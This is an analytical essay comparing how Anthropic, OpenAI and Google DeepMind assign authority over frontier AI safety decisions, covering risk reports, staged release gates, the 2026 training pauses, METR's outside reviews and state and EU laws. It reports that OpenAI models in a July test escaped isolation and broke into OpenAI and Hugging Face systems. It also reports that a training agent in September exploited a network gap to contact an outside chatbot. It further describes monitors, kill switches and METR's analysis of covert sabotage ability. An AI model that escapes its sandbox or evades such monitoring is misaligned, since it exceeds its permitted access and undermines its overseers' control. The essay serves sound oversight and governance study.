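Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. Afterwards, they inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and elects some of its directors.

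The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves if a major factor in the decision is "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models pose it anyway. A stricter check makes sense here, since a company could make this argument about almost any model. But executives don't need this approval if they conclude that the risk is low in absolute terms, because they can then make the decision without the argument.

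Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate can approve or reject its advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could also delay a release.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is less specific about who must approve a release. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that has reached a "critical capability level" can go on general release only after an appropriate corporate governance body has found its safety case adequate. An earlier version gave three internal councils as examples of such bodies. A safety case is a structured argument that the model is safe enough.

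| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Internal experts, who draft the Risk Report | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who prepare the safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | An "appropriate" governance body |
| Who can overrule | The board, through its general powers over executives | The board | No named person or body |
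| Who changes the framework | The same two officers propose; the board approves after consulting the Trust | Legal staff run updates to the *Frontier Governance Framework*; two boards' members oversee major ones | Google DeepMind reviews it at least yearly; no named approver |

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive runs the business and also makes or shares the final safety decision. US federal agencies have a similar problem when the head of a programme formally accepts its risks. A chief executive can at least enforce a decision to stop, which a more junior safety officer might struggle to do.

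Anthropic has some protection against executives ignoring its safety policy. At least 200 employees can read the unredacted Risk Report, and staff can report violations anonymously. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member receives it. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

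### OpenAI's path from research to release

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into three stages, namely research, use by staff and release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the stages in detail. Before a model enters a new stage, a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards.

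| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | The internet, staff messages, OpenAI's source code and internal systems | The model's own behaviour, filters and monitoring |
| Release | Whatever customers connect it to | The model's own behaviour, filters and later investigation |

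When OpenAI is training a new model, it doesn't rely on the model to behave well, because it considers current training methods too weak to guarantee that. It keeps the model in an isolated environment, which other AI models test by repeatedly trying to break out. If monitoring detects that the new model has reached the internet, an automatic system halts the work and calls security staff.

A central "Control Room" can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, and the system also stops the models if the Control Room fails. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on one mathematics problem. If that many agents each took one action every ten seconds, they could still take 35,000 actions in 35 seconds, so isolation matters as well as the ability to stop them.

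The first gate comes before employees use the model in ordinary work. OpenAI tests whether the model tries to bypass restrictions and replays past coding sessions to see how it behaves. It also tests how easily monitors can detect misconduct. A model is easier to catch if it writes out its plan to cheat. This gate matters because the model then gains access to the systems OpenAI uses to build and run its products. Employees who use OpenAI's coding agent must normally turn on an automated check that sends risky actions back to them, so employees decide on those actions and software handles the rest.

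Before release, OpenAI runs more tests and publishes the results. For its most capable models, it also brings in outside testers and reviews warnings raised during staff use. If the evidence is insufficient, the company may stop training or withhold the model.

It is clearer what evidence the path requires than who must review each decision. The Safety Advisory Group "may" check the decision at each stage, so a model could apparently pass a stage without the group's review. The account also does not identify who signs each review. An outsider would need that name and the reasons for the decision to know whether the review was more than a formality.

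### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into part of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had imposed a two-week pause on some training of models meant for release. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that it also put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the break-in and early evidence that Astra might be Critical as the reasons. Many other jobs stayed paused until engineers had moved them to more secure environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

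The second pause followed a smaller failure. On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in the network settings and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating 3 minutes later, but the work did not stop for another 2.5 hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent blocks.

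A 35-second switch would have saved little time if most of those 2.5 hours went on deciding whether to use it. An organisation can shorten that decision by giving the person on duty authority to stop first and investigate afterwards. The duty manager in the benefits office had this authority.

OpenAI announced the August pause in the company's name, and 日本時事新聞 does not identify any person or committee that ordered the September one. The *Preparedness Framework* gives such decisions to OpenAI's leadership, but outsiders cannot tell whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended either pause or whether anyone objected.

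Responsibility for Anthropic's pause is clearer. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developer intends). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

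These cases are good evidence that executives can stop expensive work and sometimes do. They are weaker evidence that the boards and committees above those executives can do the same, because in none of them is a board, trust or outside reviewer known to have stopped a model that executives wanted to continue.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. This conclusion rests on a chain of claims. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, such as carrying out sabotage unnoticed. Others concern how likely hidden misalignment is and whether monitoring would limit the harm.

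On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk.

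METR's reason for agreeing that a model is safe affects whether the conclusion applies to later models. If the model is safe because it cannot carry out a complicated plan unnoticed, its developer needs a new argument for a more capable successor. The old argument might carry over if the model were safe because the developer had reliably made it trustworthy. A chief executive who read only that METR "agreed" could easily approve the next model on grounds that no longer held.

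METR read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. This is probably the best argument for outside review, because the public could not have reached this conclusion from the published text.

But the reviewers worked only from a document that Anthropic had written, without the access to staff and systems that might have revealed something the company had missed or left out. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but a company with that right could suppress a more critical review.

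Access improved in October, when Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same internal access as its own risk team. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. Anthropic can still remove confidential information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

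The same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research had been low in July, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Such disagreements are valuable because a company has an interest in finding that its models are just below a threshold. However, METR cannot make Anthropic accept its reading. In *LAAF*'s terms, it can question the company in public but cannot impose consequences.

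Outside review can still change what a company publishes. METR (2026) released a review of an earlier Anthropic report, then an updated version that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text. OpenAI has since let in assessors too, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names METR and three other organisations and sets out procedures for disputes and conflicts of interest.

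### Laws that enforce a company's own promises

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with a very large amount of computing power. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they set thresholds, review safeguards before release or extensive internal use, and make sure staff carry out the framework's procedures.

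Under SB 53, the state does not decide what level of risk is acceptable. If a company's framework commits it to finishing outside tests before employees use a new model, and managers skip the tests, the attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Without that commitment, skipping the tests would not violate this part of the law. SB 53 also requires companies to report serious safety incidents and protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk.

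New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar to California's law but takes effect only on 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Congress could pre-empt both laws.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they meet binding duties in the AI Act. Its eighth safety commitment is about allocating responsibility. Signatories must assign four tasks:

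- overseeing how the company manages severe risks
- managing those risks day to day
- supporting and monitoring the people who manage them
- checking independently that the system works

The executive in charge of support and monitoring must not also run the business activities that create the risk. This is stricter than naming one accountable executive, because at least one senior person monitoring a model's launch must be someone other than the person who wants to launch it. OpenAI gives the first of the four tasks to the board of its Irish subsidiary. Its public summary does not identify who performs the other three, although regulators can see more than the public.

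| Instrument | Position in December 2026 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
| EU code and AI Act | Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these models since August 2026 | Up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
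| September 2026 accord | Signed by company heads | None of its own |

No company appears to have paid a penalty under any of these laws so far. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. Outsiders could compare the release with the framework because it was published, but the vague wording helped OpenAI defend itself.

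The fines are also small. Even for the smallest company that SB 53's main duties cover, a $1 million fine is less than one day's revenue. A lawsuit could still hurt more than the fine, because it might expose internal records and worry customers.

A company that breaks the voluntary accord that company heads signed in September 2026 may lose the trust of the other signatories, but no regulator can fine it for the breach itself. OpenAI has also said it will work with other laboratories on voluntary standards, "with or without government support". An accord can introduce rules faster than a legislature can, and it can cover companies in several countries. If a signatory copied its promises into the framework it publishes under SB 53, California could enforce them.

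### Companies that can rewrite their rules

Critics object that a company can weaken its own rules whenever they become inconvenient. Anthropic is the clearest example. It originally promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped that promise in February 2026. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to the news site Semafor.

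Anthropic's argument has some merit. If one careful company stops while less careful ones continue, the danger may be no lower and the careful company loses its influence. But a promise to stop matters most when companies are competing, and one that lapses under pressure from competitors gives the public little protection. The company's November pause suggests that it overestimated how hard it would be to stop alone, at least for six weeks.

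Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also working on a new *Preparedness Framework* (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A company can also weaken a framework without editing it, by cutting the staff who apply it. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

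Revising a safety framework does not always weaken it. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. According to Anthropic, the April version let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. After a summer of break-ins, leaving OpenAI's old rules unchanged would have been worse than revising them.

Defenders of these frameworks argue that published commitments can be checked and enforced. This is true when a company breaks its commitments without saying so. Employees, reviewers and the attorney general can compare what the company did with what it wrote, and SB 53 also bans materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. The argument is much weaker when a company openly changes its commitments. A company that makes a major change must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days,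 but it does not need anyone's permission.

Companies can also keep their most ambitious promises out of the framework they are legally required to follow. OpenAI's framework under SB 53 is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company describes as meeting "baseline legal requirements". Its *Preparedness Framework*, a separate document, can go further. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework for SB 53, so breaking a promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* might embarrass the company without violating California's requirement that it follow its framework.

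Legislators could narrow both gaps without writing the safety rules themselves. They could require each company to put all its public safety commitments in one framework, and to wait 60 days before any weaker version takes effect. The delay would prevent executives under pressure to release a model next week from removing a rule blocking it.
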